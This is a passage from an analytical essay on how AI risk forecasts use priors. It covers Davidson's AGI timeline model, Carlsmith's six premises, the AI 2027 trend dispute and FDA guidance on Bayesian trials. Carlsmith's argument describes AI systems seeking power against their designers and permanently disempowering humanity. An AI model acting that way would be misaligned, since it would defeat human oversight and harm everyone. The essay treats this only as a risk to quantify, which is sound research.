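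Davidson's reporting is unusually open. He publishes tables that vary each input in turn and an online tool where readers can enter their own. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, halving the number of virtual successes lowers the estimate from 8.9% to 6.4%, and starting the count in 2000 raises it to 12%. At 1/1000, neither change makes a noticeable difference. Changing the definition of a trial has a larger effect. If each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system is a trial, the central estimate rises from 4% to 15%, because Davidson expected computing power to grow quickly. His overall figure is 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. It is a weighted average of several versions, and he says he set the weights by intuition.

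Readers still have to distinguish the model's inputs from its outputs. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an otherwise clear explanation of the model, gives Davidson's preferred first-trial probability as 4%. His preferred input is 1/300, which produces a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Entering 4% as the first-trial probability would produce a 15% chance by that year.

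The calendar-year model has held up poorly as a forecast. Between 2020 and 2026, its central estimate for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, because the only evidence it uses from those six years is that AGI did not arrive. Over a shorter period, the 50% time horizons of leading AI models grew from minutes to many hours. Davidson warned that the framework excludes evidence about how close AGI is. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term predictions too high, but it now almost certainly makes them too low. The model is still useful as a prior, but in 2026 it needs to be updated on everything the formula leaves out.

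### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe itself by splitting an argument into premises. In this catastrophe, AI systems seek power against their designers' intentions and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands what it could gain from power over people (65%).
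2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion in damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

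The first three figures multiply to about 21%. Since the total is about 5%, the last three premises together must have a probability of roughly a quarter.

The first premise requires a timeline estimate. Carlsmith based the 65% on a personal forecast, informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion, and invited readers to substitute their own. Davidson's formula with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 12% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2070. AGI isn't quite what the premise describes, but replacing 65% with 12% would lower the total from 5% to about 1%.

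Multiplying the probabilities of separate premises makes a disagreement easier to locate, but the number of premises can affect the answer. If someone is reluctant to give any premise more than 90%, an argument with six premises can't produce a risk above 53%, and one with 12 can't produce a risk above 28%. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if someone built the relevant AI systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith raises all three problems, treats the total as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, and restates the argument with fewer premises and in terms of things going well.

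Carlsmith calls the 5% "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 it had risen to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the premises. Raising the third premise from 40% to 80% would double the estimate, but so would many combinations of smaller changes, so readers can't tell which probabilities Carlsmith had revised. Open Philanthropy also asked other researchers to review the argument and supply their own probabilities. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turned the six premises into an interactive model, the median of the reviewers' totals was 9.15%, and a few reviewers were reluctant to accept this way of dividing the question.

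### Does uncertainty about the premises lower the risk?

An essay entered in a forecasting contest argued that estimates of this kind are too high because they ignore uncertainty about each step. Its author surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises with no deadline and the assumption that someone would build advanced AI. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. The author then ran 5,000 simulations, each time picking a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplying the answers. The geometric mean of the resulting odds corresponds to a risk of 1.6%. About half of the simulations gave less than 3%, and about one in 20 gave 50% or more.

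A smaller example shows why this happens. Suppose there are six steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, averaging 60%. The average of the product is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The median case has three steps at 30% and three at 90%, which multiply to 2.0%. Low values reduce the product by a larger factor than high values can raise it, since no step can exceed 100%. Most cases therefore fall below the average, which a few high ones pull up.

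The main objection is that the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean. If we are equally likely to live in a world where the risk is 0.1% and one where it is 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 5.05%, and a fair bet would use that number. For the survey, the arithmetic mean of the simulations was 9.65%. The arithmetic mean is the right summary because the essay presents its simulations as worlds we might live in, though the geometric mean can be suitable for combining forecasters' estimates.

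Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts are inflated, partly because of the logarithmic scoring rule. They argue that it penalizes underestimates so heavily that an uncertain forecaster should answer near the top of their range. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 0.1% and 10% does get the best expected score by answering 5.05%, far above the geometric mean of 1%. But 5.05% is the forecaster's overall probability, the average of the two, so the rule rewards an honest answer.

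*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* demonstrates the same point with Carlsmith's own figures. Adding uncertainty around each premise lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean. The paper concludes that the apparent fall in risk is an illusion, and supports this by reversing the argument. Suppose catastrophe happens unless people solve six problems, and the chance of solving each is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. The mean chance of survival is again 4.7% and the median 2.0%, so the median risk of catastrophe is now higher than the mean. Uncertainty about the steps is therefore not in itself a reason to think the risk is lower, since it raises the median risk when the argument is written in terms of success.

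The essay borrowed its method from research on why we see no alien civilisations. That research estimates the probability that there are none at all, and uncertainty about a product does make very low values more likely. For AI, the spread matters if further research could reveal whether the risk is low or high, because a government might then choose a different policy in each case. The essay's recommendation to look for such evidence therefore still holds, despite the objection to its headline figure.

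The simulations can also lower the arithmetic mean, because they mix answers from different people, as if someone's view of one step had nothing to do with their view of the next. Suppose an optimist gives 30% for each of the six steps and a pessimist gives 90%. Their totals are 0.07% and 53%, which average 26.6%. Mixing their answers at random reduces the average to 4.7%. In the survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the arithmetic mean from about 10% to 17%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Some respondents had skipped questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but assuming the steps were independent seems to have cut the average risk estimate by nearly half.

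### Projecting a trend: the dispute over AI 2027

Timeline forecasts can also start from a measured trend, which seems to leave less room for priors. The best-known dispute about such a forecast concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Part of its timeline model extended the growth of AI time horizons until AI could replace the best human programmers. The model gave substantial weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

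Critics charged that this assumption made the result insensitive to the starting conditions. The arithmetic is easy to check. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, n doublings take

10 × T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 10T, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes six months, the horizon becomes infinite within five years, whatever its starting length. The next table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of 1,000 hours. These figures are illustrative, not the AI Futures Project's own settings.

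| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 6 months | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 months | 39 months |
| 1 minute | 95 months | 49 months |
| 1 second | 131 months | 54 months |

If today's AI could manage only one-second tasks instead of one-hour tasks, the result would come almost six years later under the constant trend and 15 months later under the accelerating trend. Under the accelerating trend, then, the date depends little on the measured horizon, which is the main piece of data, and a great deal on the assumed rate of acceleration. If each doubling were 5% faster than the last instead of 10%, the upper limit would be ten years instead of five.

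The modellers replied that they expected acceleration because an AI that can complete a month-long project may need few new skills to complete a two-month one, and an AI with all the abilities of a skilled person could complete tasks of any length. They accepted some of the criticism and have since revised the model, at first towards later dates. Their argument for including acceleration is fair, and METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic gives it some support. But neither shows whether each doubling should be 10% faster, 5% faster or no faster after a single jump, and the forecast depends on which it is.

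More past data may not settle which growth curve to project. In a Bayesian refit of METR's time-horizon data, four growth curves fitted the past about equally well but diverged afterwards. When several curves predict the observed data equally well, the Bayes factors between them are close to 1, so each curve's posterior probability stays close to the prior the analyst gave it.

Two curves that are hard to tell apart on past data can give very different projections. Suppose horizons have doubled 12 times in six years. On one curve, every doubling took six months. On the other, the first took just over seven months and each later one took 3% less time than the one before. Over those six years, the curves never differ by more than a factor of about 1.5, which would be very hard to detect when the 95% interval for a single model's horizon can span a factor of 12. Three years after that period,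 they differ by a factor of about 4.5, and six years after it, by a factor of about 140. An analyst who fits only one curve will report an interval that leaves out the other, however many tasks the AI models have attempted.

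## How clinical trials choose, report and test priors

Drug trials usually have far more data than forecasts of catastrophe do, but the companies that run them have a financial stake in the result. A company that could choose any prior could get a favourable result almost regardless of what happened to the patients.

Suppose a drug raised the recovery rate among adults by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 2. The company then tests it on 100 children, and the estimated effect is zero, with a standard error of 5. If the company uses the adult result as its prior, the combined estimate for children is a benefit of 8.6 points, and the probability that the drug helps them is above 99.99%. The FDA warns in its 2026 draft guidance that, without some discount, adult evidence would often meet the usual criteria for success by itself and overwhelm the results of the children's trial.

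Doing without a declared prior would not solve the problem, because conventional trials also depend on earlier beliefs (Ji 2026, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*).

### Sceptics and enthusiasts

In *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994) saw no reason to single out one prior as correct, because informed people start from different beliefs. They recommended analysing a trial under a "community of priors", which might include a flat prior, a prior based on doctors' opinions or earlier trials, and sceptical and enthusiastic priors to mark the reasonable limits on either side.

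They gave a recipe for the last two. The sceptical prior is centred on no effect and gives a 5% chance that the true effect is larger than the one the trial was designed to detect. The enthusiastic prior is centred on that hoped-for effect and has the same spread, so it gives a 5% chance that the treatment does harm. For a trial with a two-sided 5% test and a 90% chance of detecting the hoped-for effect, the weight of either prior relative to the planned trial is

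n₀/n = [1.645 / (1.960 + 1.282)]² ≈ 0.257

The sceptic therefore reasons as if an earlier trial a quarter of the size had shown no difference. At the end of the trial, a P value of 0.05 leaves the sceptic 96% sure of a benefit, and being 97.5% sure requires a P value of about 0.028. If the organisers look at the data a quarter of the way through, being 97.5% sure requires a P value of about 0.005, because the prior then has as much weight as the data. Sceptical priors thus make it harder to stop a trial early when good early results are due to chance.

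Spiegelhalter and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the recipe: it relies on the trial's designers having a realistic effect in mind. If the designers double the effect they hope to detect, the sceptical prior becomes twice as wide and is equivalent to data from a quarter as many patients, so an over-optimistic company would face a weaker test.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend that, when deciding whether to stop a trial, the organisers check whether the result would persuade the people most inclined to doubt it. Those people are sceptics if the data show a benefit or a harm, and enthusiasts if the data show little or no effect.

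Priors based on opinion can differ widely even within one team. Before a trial of an accelerated radiotherapy schedule for head and neck cancer, nine participating doctors each spread 100% over possible changes in two-year disease-free survival. Two of the doctors' distributions did not overlap at all. Spiegelhalter and colleagues took the arithmetic average of the nine, which gave a median improvement of 11 percentage points and a weight of 77 events, compared with 218 expected in the trial. A geometric average would have failed, because every possible range had been given zero by at least one doctor. *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a British review of methods for assessing health technologies, warns that subjective priors tend to have predictable biases and suggests using standard sceptical and enthusiastic priors to find the reasonable range. It also says that anyone who wants a prior taken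 seriously must state the evidence for it.

### One cancer trial under five priors

Spiegelhalter and colleagues illustrate the method with a UK Medical Research Council trial that compared high-energy neutron therapy with conventional photon radiotherapy for pelvic cancers. In January 1990 a committee reviewed interim results from 151 patients, 59 of whom had died. The death rate was about 1.5 times as high with neutrons, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 2.5, so the result was not statistically significant.

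Before any results from the trial were disclosed, interviewers asked ten clinicians and physicists what they expected and what would change their practice. On average, they would use neutrons routinely only if neutrons raised one-year survival from 50% to at least 61.5%, which corresponds to a death rate 0.70 times the rate with photons. The group's prior gave a 26% chance of a benefit at least that large and a 28% chance that neutrons were worse. A second prior came from earlier randomised trials, which had favoured photons.

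On a logarithmic scale, the calculation is the same weighted average as before, with deaths as the unit of information. The clinicians' prior has a mean of −0.169 and carries the weight of 48 deaths. The trial's estimate is 0.416, from 59 deaths. The posterior mean is

(48 × −0.169 + 59 × 0.416) / (48 + 59) = 0.154

which converts to a ratio of 1.17. The first three rows below use the priors in the paper. The last two apply its sceptical and enthusiastic recipe to the same data, with the smallest worthwhile benefit as the hoped-for effect.

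| Prior | Weight of the prior, in deaths | Death rate with neutrons relative to photons (95% CrI) | Chance that neutrons are worse | Chance of a worthwhile benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 1.52 (0.91–2.53) | 94.5% | 0.2% |
| Clinicians' opinion | 48 | 1.17 (0.80–1.70) | 79% | 0.4% |
| Earlier trials | 138 | 1.69 (1.28–2.23) | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| Sceptical | 86 | 1.18 (0.86–1.64) | 85% | 0.1% |
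| Enthusiastic | 86 | 0.96 (0.69–1.33) | 40% | 2.9% |

The table's most relevant column is the chance of a worthwhile benefit, because the case for continuing to assign patients to neutrons depended on it. That chance is below 3% under every prior, including the enthusiast's. The table therefore supports the principal investigator's decision to stop recruiting, which the committee approved.

The conclusion that neutrons are worse than photons is less secure, because its probability ranges from 40% to more than 99.9% depending on the prior. Someone who reported only the row based on earlier trials could present the harm as established. Spiegelhalter and colleagues thought that prior called for caution because the patients in those trials had received different doses. The trial gives good grounds for concluding that neutrons were not worth using routinely, but much weaker evidence that they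 caused deaths.

The rows differ because three of the five priors carry more weight than the 59 deaths in the trial.

Another useful test is to work out how strong a prior would have to be to reverse the decision. Spiegelhalter and colleagues mention that, by convention, a committee might consider stopping when the chance of a worthwhile benefit is below 2.5% or 5%. The enthusiast's chance was 2.9%, so under the 2.5% limit the enthusiast would have wanted slightly more data. To raise the chance above 5%, an enthusiast with the same central expectation would need a prior worth about 132 deaths, more than twice as many as had occurred in the trial. The earlier trials carried roughly that much weight, but their results were in the opposite direction from the enthusiast's expectation.

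### From medical devices to drugs

US regulators accepted these methods for devices first. FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) explains that devices usually act physically and locally, so studies of an earlier version are often a good guide to how a slightly modified one will perform. This reasoning is harder to apply to drugs, which can affect the whole body.

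The device guidance already contains most of the later rules for drugs. A company should agree its prior with the agency before the trial begins, include unfavourable studies as well as favourable ones, and not switch between a Bayesian and a conventional analysis once the trial has started. The prior may be too informative if the earlier studies had many more patients than the new one, and the agency judges this case by case.

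The FDA was wary of priors based on expert opinion, warning that approval could be "delayed or jeopardized" if advisory panel members disagreed with the opinions behind the prior. A panel may also question a prior the agency has already accepted, so early agreement with the agency reduces the company's risk but does not remove it.

Companies were using Bayesian methods for drugs and biological products before comparable guidance existed for those products. One example is Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria to prevent repeated *Clostridioides difficile* infections. The analysis of its main trial formally combined the results with those of an earlier, smaller trial. The FDA approved Rebyota in 2022.

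The FDA published its draft guidance for drugs and biologics in January 2026, to meet a commitment it made when Congress renewed the fees that companies pay for drug reviews. It invited comments until 13 March. In June, Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) still described it as a draft, and the FDA does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

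Even a final version of the guidance would be advisory. In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The binding requirements are in the statutes and in the regulations on applications to test and sell drugs and biologics, which the FDA cites in its notice announcing the draft. A company that needs an exemption to test an unapproved device must submit a complete report of earlier investigations, which makes it harder to leave disappointing ones out of the prior.

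A company may ignore the agency's advice, but it then has to persuade the same agency that its evidence is good enough, so in practice the advice is closer to an obligation than it sounds.

### What the 2026 draft asks for

The company should choose its prior in advance and write it into the protocol, with the evidence and reasoning behind it. If the prior borrows results from other studies, the company also has to explain why borrowing is necessary and why those studies are relevant. It should set its rules for including studies before searching for them, list the ones it left out and say why, and consider evidence that the treatment may not work. The FDA adds that it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the results to be borrowed. Otherwise a company could try several methods and keep the one that makes its treatment look best.

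The company should also state how much information the prior carries. In the example of the children's trial, the adult estimate has a standard error of 2, and the estimate from the 100 children has one of 5. Precision is proportional to the number of patients, so the adult result carries (5/2)², or 6.25, times as much information as the trial, equivalent to 625 children. Most reviewers would see at once that such a prior should not outweigh the data from the 100 children in the trial. If the company counts the adult evidence at a tenth of its full weight, the prior is equivalent to about 63 children and supplies 38% of the total information.

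A prior's effective sample size can depend on the trial's result, so the FDA wants companies to report that size over the whole plausible range of outcomes, including its average and maximum.

The next requirement is to find out how often the design would lead to the wrong conclusion. The company first states what will count as success, usually in the form

P(d > a) > c

where d is the effect of the treatment, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. It then simulates many trials, with the drug working in some and failing in others, and counts the successes. For the children's trial, suppose that a is zero and c is 97.5%. The simulation is simple enough to replace with a direct calculation.

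| Use of the adult evidence | P(drug helps) if the trial finds no effect | P(drug helps) if the trial finds 8 points | Chance of success if the drug does nothing | Chance of success if the true effect is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 94.5% | 2.5% | 52% |
| One tenth of full weight | 84% | 98.7% | 11% | 77% |
| Mixture | 70% | 98.8% | 10% | 76% |
| Full weight | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

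In a trial of 100 children, borrowing at a tenth of full weight raises the chance of recognising an effective drug from 52% to 77%. Reaching 77% without borrowing would take about 184 children. But with this borrowing, a useless drug passes 11% of the time instead of 2.5%. At full weight, the trial is pointless because the drug passes whatever the results.

In trials that do not borrow, c is usually set so that a useless drug passes no more than 2.5% of the time. The FDA accepts that this limit may not suit trials that do borrow. It also rejects the increase in false positives as a measure of how much a prior matters, partly because someone who borrows favourable evidence has already assumed that an effect of zero is unlikely. If the company and the agency agree to drop the 2.5% limit, they can instead assess how often a declared success would be correct.

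Calculating that figure requires a further prior. The FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company will use on the real data, from design priors, which give the probability of each possible true effect in the simulation. Suppose a design prior gives equal chances to no effect and an effect of 10 points. With adult evidence at a tenth of full weight, 88% of declared successes would be correct. If the design prior instead gave the drug a 90% chance of working, 98.5% would be correct. A company could make its design look reliable by assuming that most drugs work, so the FDA also wants to see pessimistic design priors.

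Some statisticians think the agency still pays too much attention to conventional error rates. Ji cites Frank Harrell's argument that tying Bayesian decisions to these rates causes confusion, because decision-makers need the probability that the drug works, given the results. That is the right number for a doctor who trusts the prior. A regulator also has to consider companies whose priors are too optimistic, and the error rates show how often useless drugs would pass if the prior is wrong.

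Companies also have to plan for prior-data conflict, which occurs when the results are surprising under the prior. In the children's trial, the full adult prior gives only a 3% chance of a result as low as zero. The conflict was milder in the neutron trial, where the clinicians' prior gave about a 7% chance of data as unfavourable to neutrons as the committee saw. A conflict can mean that the prior was wrong, that the trial was unlucky, or that the two groups of patients really differ, and it is impossible to tell which from the posterior alone.

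One safeguard is to reduce the weight of the earlier evidence by a fixed factor, as in the table's second row. Another is to use a prior that automatically loses influence when it disagrees with the data. The mixture in the third row starts with equal weights on the adult result and on a vague prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the children's trial finds an effect of 8 points, the weight on the adult result rises from 50% to 79%. If the trial finds no effect, the weight falls only to 41%, because a trial of 100 children is too small to contradict the adult evidence decisively. In this example, the mixture lets a useless drug pass almost as often as the fixed discount does, so a company would have to show the simulations to justify its design, because pointing out that the prior adapts wouldn't be enough.

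Finally, the company should plan and report a prior sensitivity analysis. If the main analysis borrows, the report should also give the results with more borrowing, less borrowing and none. For the children's trial with an estimated effect of 8 points, this would show that the drug meets the 97.5% standard only when the analysis borrows from the adult data. The agency could still approve the drug, but reviewers would know exactly which assumption the approval rested on. The report should also assess whether the prior conflicts with the data and include the computer code, with enough detail for someone else to reproduce the numbers.

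Spiegelhalter and colleagues thought sceptical priors particularly suitable for regulators, but the FDA gives them a limited role. It says they have not been standard practice in drug development, and suggests considering them where similar drugs have repeatedly failed or where a new drug is unlikely to be much better than an existing one. It doesn't require a sceptical analysis of every trial.

### Prior sensitivity and other kinds of sensitivity

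Trial reports often use "sensitivity analysis" in a different sense. The International Council for Harmonisation, which develops common standards for drug regulators, covers it in ICH E9(R1), a guideline on estimands. An estimand is an exact statement of what a trial is meant to measure, such as the effect of being prescribed a drug whether or not patients keep taking it, or the effect if everyone took it as directed. Sensitivity analysis in this sense tests the assumptions needed to estimate that quantity, especially those about missing data.

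Suppose 100 patients receive a drug, 100 receive a placebo, and ten in each group drop out before the end. Of those who remain, 45 recover with the drug and 36 with the placebo. If the missing patients did as well as the others in their group, the recovery rates are 50% and 40%. If instead none of the missing drug patients recovered, the drug's rate is 45% and its benefit falls from 10 percentage points to 5, even though neither calculation used a prior on the drug's effect.

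A result can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Changing the prior does not show whether patients left because the drug made them ill, and an overly optimistic prior can go unnoticed if only the assumptions about missing patients are changed. For example, Hong and colleagues followed ICH E9(R1) in their AI uplift trial, which did not require them to vary their priors. The FDA expects a Bayesian trial to include both analyses.

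A prior taken from an earlier trial describes the wrong quantity if that trial measured the effect of taking a drug as directed and the new one measures the effect of being prescribed it. The FDA suggests reanalysing the old data to match the new trial, but this is impossible if nobody followed patients after they stopped treatment. It also warns that reanalysis can introduce bias, by fitting the new method to results in the old data that were favourable by chance.

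### Why companies follow the rules

Most of this advice would be easy to ignore if nobody could enforce it. The Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines give researchers similar advice on checking priors, but only editors and reviewers can insist on it, and most applied Bayesian studies in psychology have left out the sensitivity analysis. A drug company faces an agency that can refuse to approve its product, so it has good reason to settle the prior early, because a later dispute could cost it years of sales.

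Companies submit the protocol to the FDA before the trial, so reviewers can compare the prior in the final report with the planned one. A company that tried ten priors after seeing the data and reported the most favorable one would have to explain why it differed from the protocol. For devices, the FDA also asks for the data and the analysis program and verifies the results itself, sometimes with different software.

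These checks would be much less useful if the outcome were hard to measure. Deaths, relapses and infections occur within months or years, so data can eventually contradict a prior. The designers of a large trial of the heart drug propranolol used five European trials of similar drugs to predict a 28% reduction in deaths, which is what the trial found. The match was partly luck, since the standard error of the prediction was about 10 points. The specialists in neutron therapy had leaned slightly towards expecting a benefit, and 59 deaths were enough to show that the large improvement they wanted was very unlikely.

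## Should AI risk estimates follow the same rules?

The FDA expects a drug company to choose its prior before the trial, justify it and show what happens under other priors. No regulator holds AI developers to comparable rules, and researchers' practices vary. The table compares six estimates on the main requirements. Surveys and tournaments have no declared prior, so their rows cover the nearest equivalents, such as the wording of the questions. Researchers may have completed a step marked "Unknown".

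| Estimate | Prior stated | Reason given | Fixed before the data | Alternatives tried | Code or raw answers public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons (slope penalty) | Yes, when METR corrected it; unknown before then | No; METR says it was not well motivated | Unknown | Yes, but after METR found the mistake | Partly: outsiders have reanalysed the results, but most tasks are private |
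| Hong and colleagues' pooled uplift estimate | Only as "weakly informative"; the values are in the code | Briefly | No, the analysis was post hoc | Four model structures, but no reported change of prior | Code public |
| Ransomware model by Murray and colleagues | Yes, as ranges | Yes, with sources and expert review | Baselines came before the uplift estimates | Human and simulated experts; other baselines unknown | Unknown |
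| AI Impacts survey | No separate prior; wording published | Unknown | Yes, random assignment of wordings | Several wordings, but only percentages for catastrophe | Unknown |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | No separate prior | Forecasters wrote out their reasons | First forecasts came before the debate | Results by group; other aggregation rules unknown | Individual forecasts public |
| Davidson's calendar-year model | Yes | Yes, four reference classes | No, everyone knew AGI had not arrived | Yes, each input in turn | Online tool public; code unknown |

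No estimate clearly meets every requirement, though Davidson's comes close. He could hardly have fixed his prior before seeing the data, which consisted of 64 years without AGI. Hong and colleagues could have done so by including the pooled model and its priors in the detailed analysis plan they registered.

### Arguments for adopting the rules

Disclosure costs little when an estimate already comes from a statistical model. In the scoring method from *Don't Pass@k*, the prior consists of one imaginary answer in each category, such as right and wrong, plus any earlier trials that the evaluator reuses. If answers are either right or wrong, and the evaluator reuses D old trials per question and runs N new ones, the prior's share of the information is

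(2 + D) / (2 + D + N)

With no old trials and 80 new ones, the prior supplies 2.4%. With 16 old trials and 4 new ones, it supplies 82%. A reader can see the difference from D and N alone. The method also uses exact formulas instead of simulations, so trying another prior takes almost no computing time.

The rules would also make it harder to pick a convenient answer. Suppose a safety policy required extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above eight hours. METR's analyses of Claude Opus 4.6 gave estimates from 5 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours, so a developer could use a respectable method to justify a figure on either side of the threshold. It might prefer a short horizon to avoid the safeguards, or a long one to impress customers. Jackson and colleagues write that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present their risks as low. A developer that had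 to choose its analysis in advance might still choose badly, but it would do so before knowing the result.

Finally, critics can challenge a specific input if they can see it. Murray and colleagues tested this on one of their cybersecurity reviewers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities he was due to assess, along with the written reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test was very small. A reviewer who catches only half of all errors would catch all three one time in eight. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for this reviewer's detection rate runs from 40% to 99%. Honest mistakes may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

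Where the inputs are missing, as in Carlsmith's revised estimate, critics can dispute only the total.

### Objections to the rules

Many forecasters have no separate prior to disclose. Someone could reach a forecast of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, by starting at 1% and finding evidence that multiplies the odds by 5.2, or by starting at 50% and finding evidence that divides them by 19. A forecaster who had done neither would have to invent a starting point if required to disclose a prior, and readers might take it seriously. This objection seems right for existing forecasts. In new studies, researchers can record a forecast before and after people see a particular piece of evidence, but even the first forecast reflects everything the person had already read. Researchers can disclose how they obtained and combined the forecasts.

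A sensitivity analysis may also produce a range too wide to guide a decision. A minister may learn little from being told that the chance of extinction is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and campaigners on each side will quote the end they prefer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions can shift significantly across plausible inputs when data are sparse.

Hiding the range does not make an estimate more certain, and a wide range is a problem only if it crosses the point at which the decision changes. The ransomware model's estimate of annual damage ranged from $24 million to $280 million, depending on how one read a single statistic. If AI doubled the damage, it would add between $24 million and $280 million a year. That is below a regulator's limit of $500 million in added damage on every reading. If the limit were $100 million, the regulator could not tell whether the added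 damage exceeded it, but would know which statistic to check first.

This reply works less well for extinction, where checking one statistic won't settle much. The regulator then needs a separate rule for deciding what to do, as with imprecise probability. The right level of caution also depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may call for upper-bound estimates, while a rough sense of direction may be enough for choosing between safeguards.

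Analysts can also slant a robustness check by choosing which alternative priors to include. For example, the developer of the AI agent that completed 300 test jobs without a forbidden action might have promised no more than 1,000 failures per million jobs. It could start from Beta(1, 9999) and try Beta(1, 4999) and Beta(1, 19999) as alternatives, which would give estimates of 97, 189 and 49 failures per million. All three are far below the limit, so the developer could call the result robust, even though the uniform prior would have given about 3,300, more than three times the limit.

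One remedy is for a standards body to choose the alternatives, or for the developer to let a critic choose one. Another is to report how strong the prior must be for the conclusion to hold. Under a prior of the form Beta(1, N − 1), the estimate after 300 clean jobs is 1/(N + 300). This is below one in a thousand only if N is greater than 700, so the agent passes only for someone whose prior carries the weight of more than 700 jobs. Readers can judge whether such confidence is reasonable without relying on the developer's list of alternatives. The developer can still lower the threshold by choosing a different form of prior. With Beta(0.5, N − 0.5), it drops to 200.

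Language models could generate the alternatives, which would take the choice away from the analyst. Jackson and colleagues discuss AutoElicit, a system that uses a language model to produce priors for simple statistical models. But its designers tested it on structured tasks such as clinical classification, and other researchers found that language models gave inconsistent priors and favoured well-documented subjects. It is also circular to ask a language model for the prior in an assessment of how dangerous language models are. Anyone who does so should at least publish the prompt and compare several models.

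### Inputs that are unsafe to publish

Some inputs could help attackers. For example, a biological risk model that lists the chance of failure at each step would show them where to seek help. Other inputs are commercially valuable, such as the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of the company's progress.

Participants at a workshop of 22 experts held by Jackson and colleagues supported tiered disclosure, in which the public would see the general findings and trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and numbers. These bodies' access would depend on their security clearance and legal role.

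Participants also suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its numbers, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. But a reader who has only the structure cannot test priors by varying the numbers. Developers could partly solve this by publishing how much the result changes when each hidden input goes from the bottom of its range to the top. Outsiders would then know which inputs matter most, but someone with access would still have to judge whether the ranges were reasonable.

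That person needs to be independent. The workshop advised that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. Participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a neutral body that collects safety reports because airlines were reluctant to give them directly to their regulator. They also suggested safe harbours, which protect people from legal consequences when they disclose a risk in good faith before anyone has a fix for it. Without this protection, a company might worry that the top of an honest range would be used against it in a lawsuit.

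Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered transparency, safe harbours and incentives for companies to disclose their assumptions and evidence in a structured form. These proposals come from a single workshop, and the paper does not test them. Some of its authors also developed the two modelling methods it compares. Still, tiered disclosure is a good answer to the objection about hazardous inputs, as long as the bodies in the upper tier have the staff and authority to challenge what they see.

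### When a complete form makes a weak number look strong

Davidson's model has one of the best results in the audit table, yet its calendar-year version has forecast poorly. Readers who judged estimates by how many criteria they met would have trusted it too much. Applying the rules for drug trials to AI risk estimates could even do harm. Doctors may trust a trial's result partly because patients' outcomes can show that the prior was wrong, and readers might give similar trust to an extinction forecast reported in a similar form, without any such check.

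Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show that a model of catastrophe is accurate until its predictions have been compared with outcomes, but the purpose of the model is to help prevent those outcomes. They suggest validating parts of the model instead. If a risk model includes the chance that a novice completes a laboratory task with AI's help, researchers can compare that figure with the result of a randomised trial. A model that had used the completion rate expected by the designers of the laboratory uplift trial would have needed a large correction.

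Part of the remedy is to require each estimate to report how much it relies on its prior. Readers are less likely to mistake an estimate for a measurement if it states that "the prior supplies 95% of the information". But nobody can calculate that percentage for a forecaster's unaided judgement, so the problem has no complete solution for extinction forecasts.

### Different rules for different evidence

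These objections apply mostly to forecasts and risk models, and much less to trials and evaluations, which suggests that the rules should depend on the kind of evidence. One way to test this is to check what such rules would have revealed about existing estimates, and what they would have missed.

| Evidence | What researchers would report | What this would have revealed | What it would have missed |
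|---|---|---|---|
| Trials and evaluations | Results under several priors, with the weight of each | The slope penalty, whose removal cut recent time horizons by up to 20% | The five research tasks behind most of a 40% drop in one model's horizon |
| Misuse risk models | Baselines, the range of each input and the sources rejected | A figure of 40% for data theft where other sources gave 83% to 96% | Links between inputs |
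| Surveys and tournaments | Question wording, respondent mix and several aggregation rules | A combined forecast of 2.2% by the median and 12% by the mean | The effect of any answer format that nobody tried |

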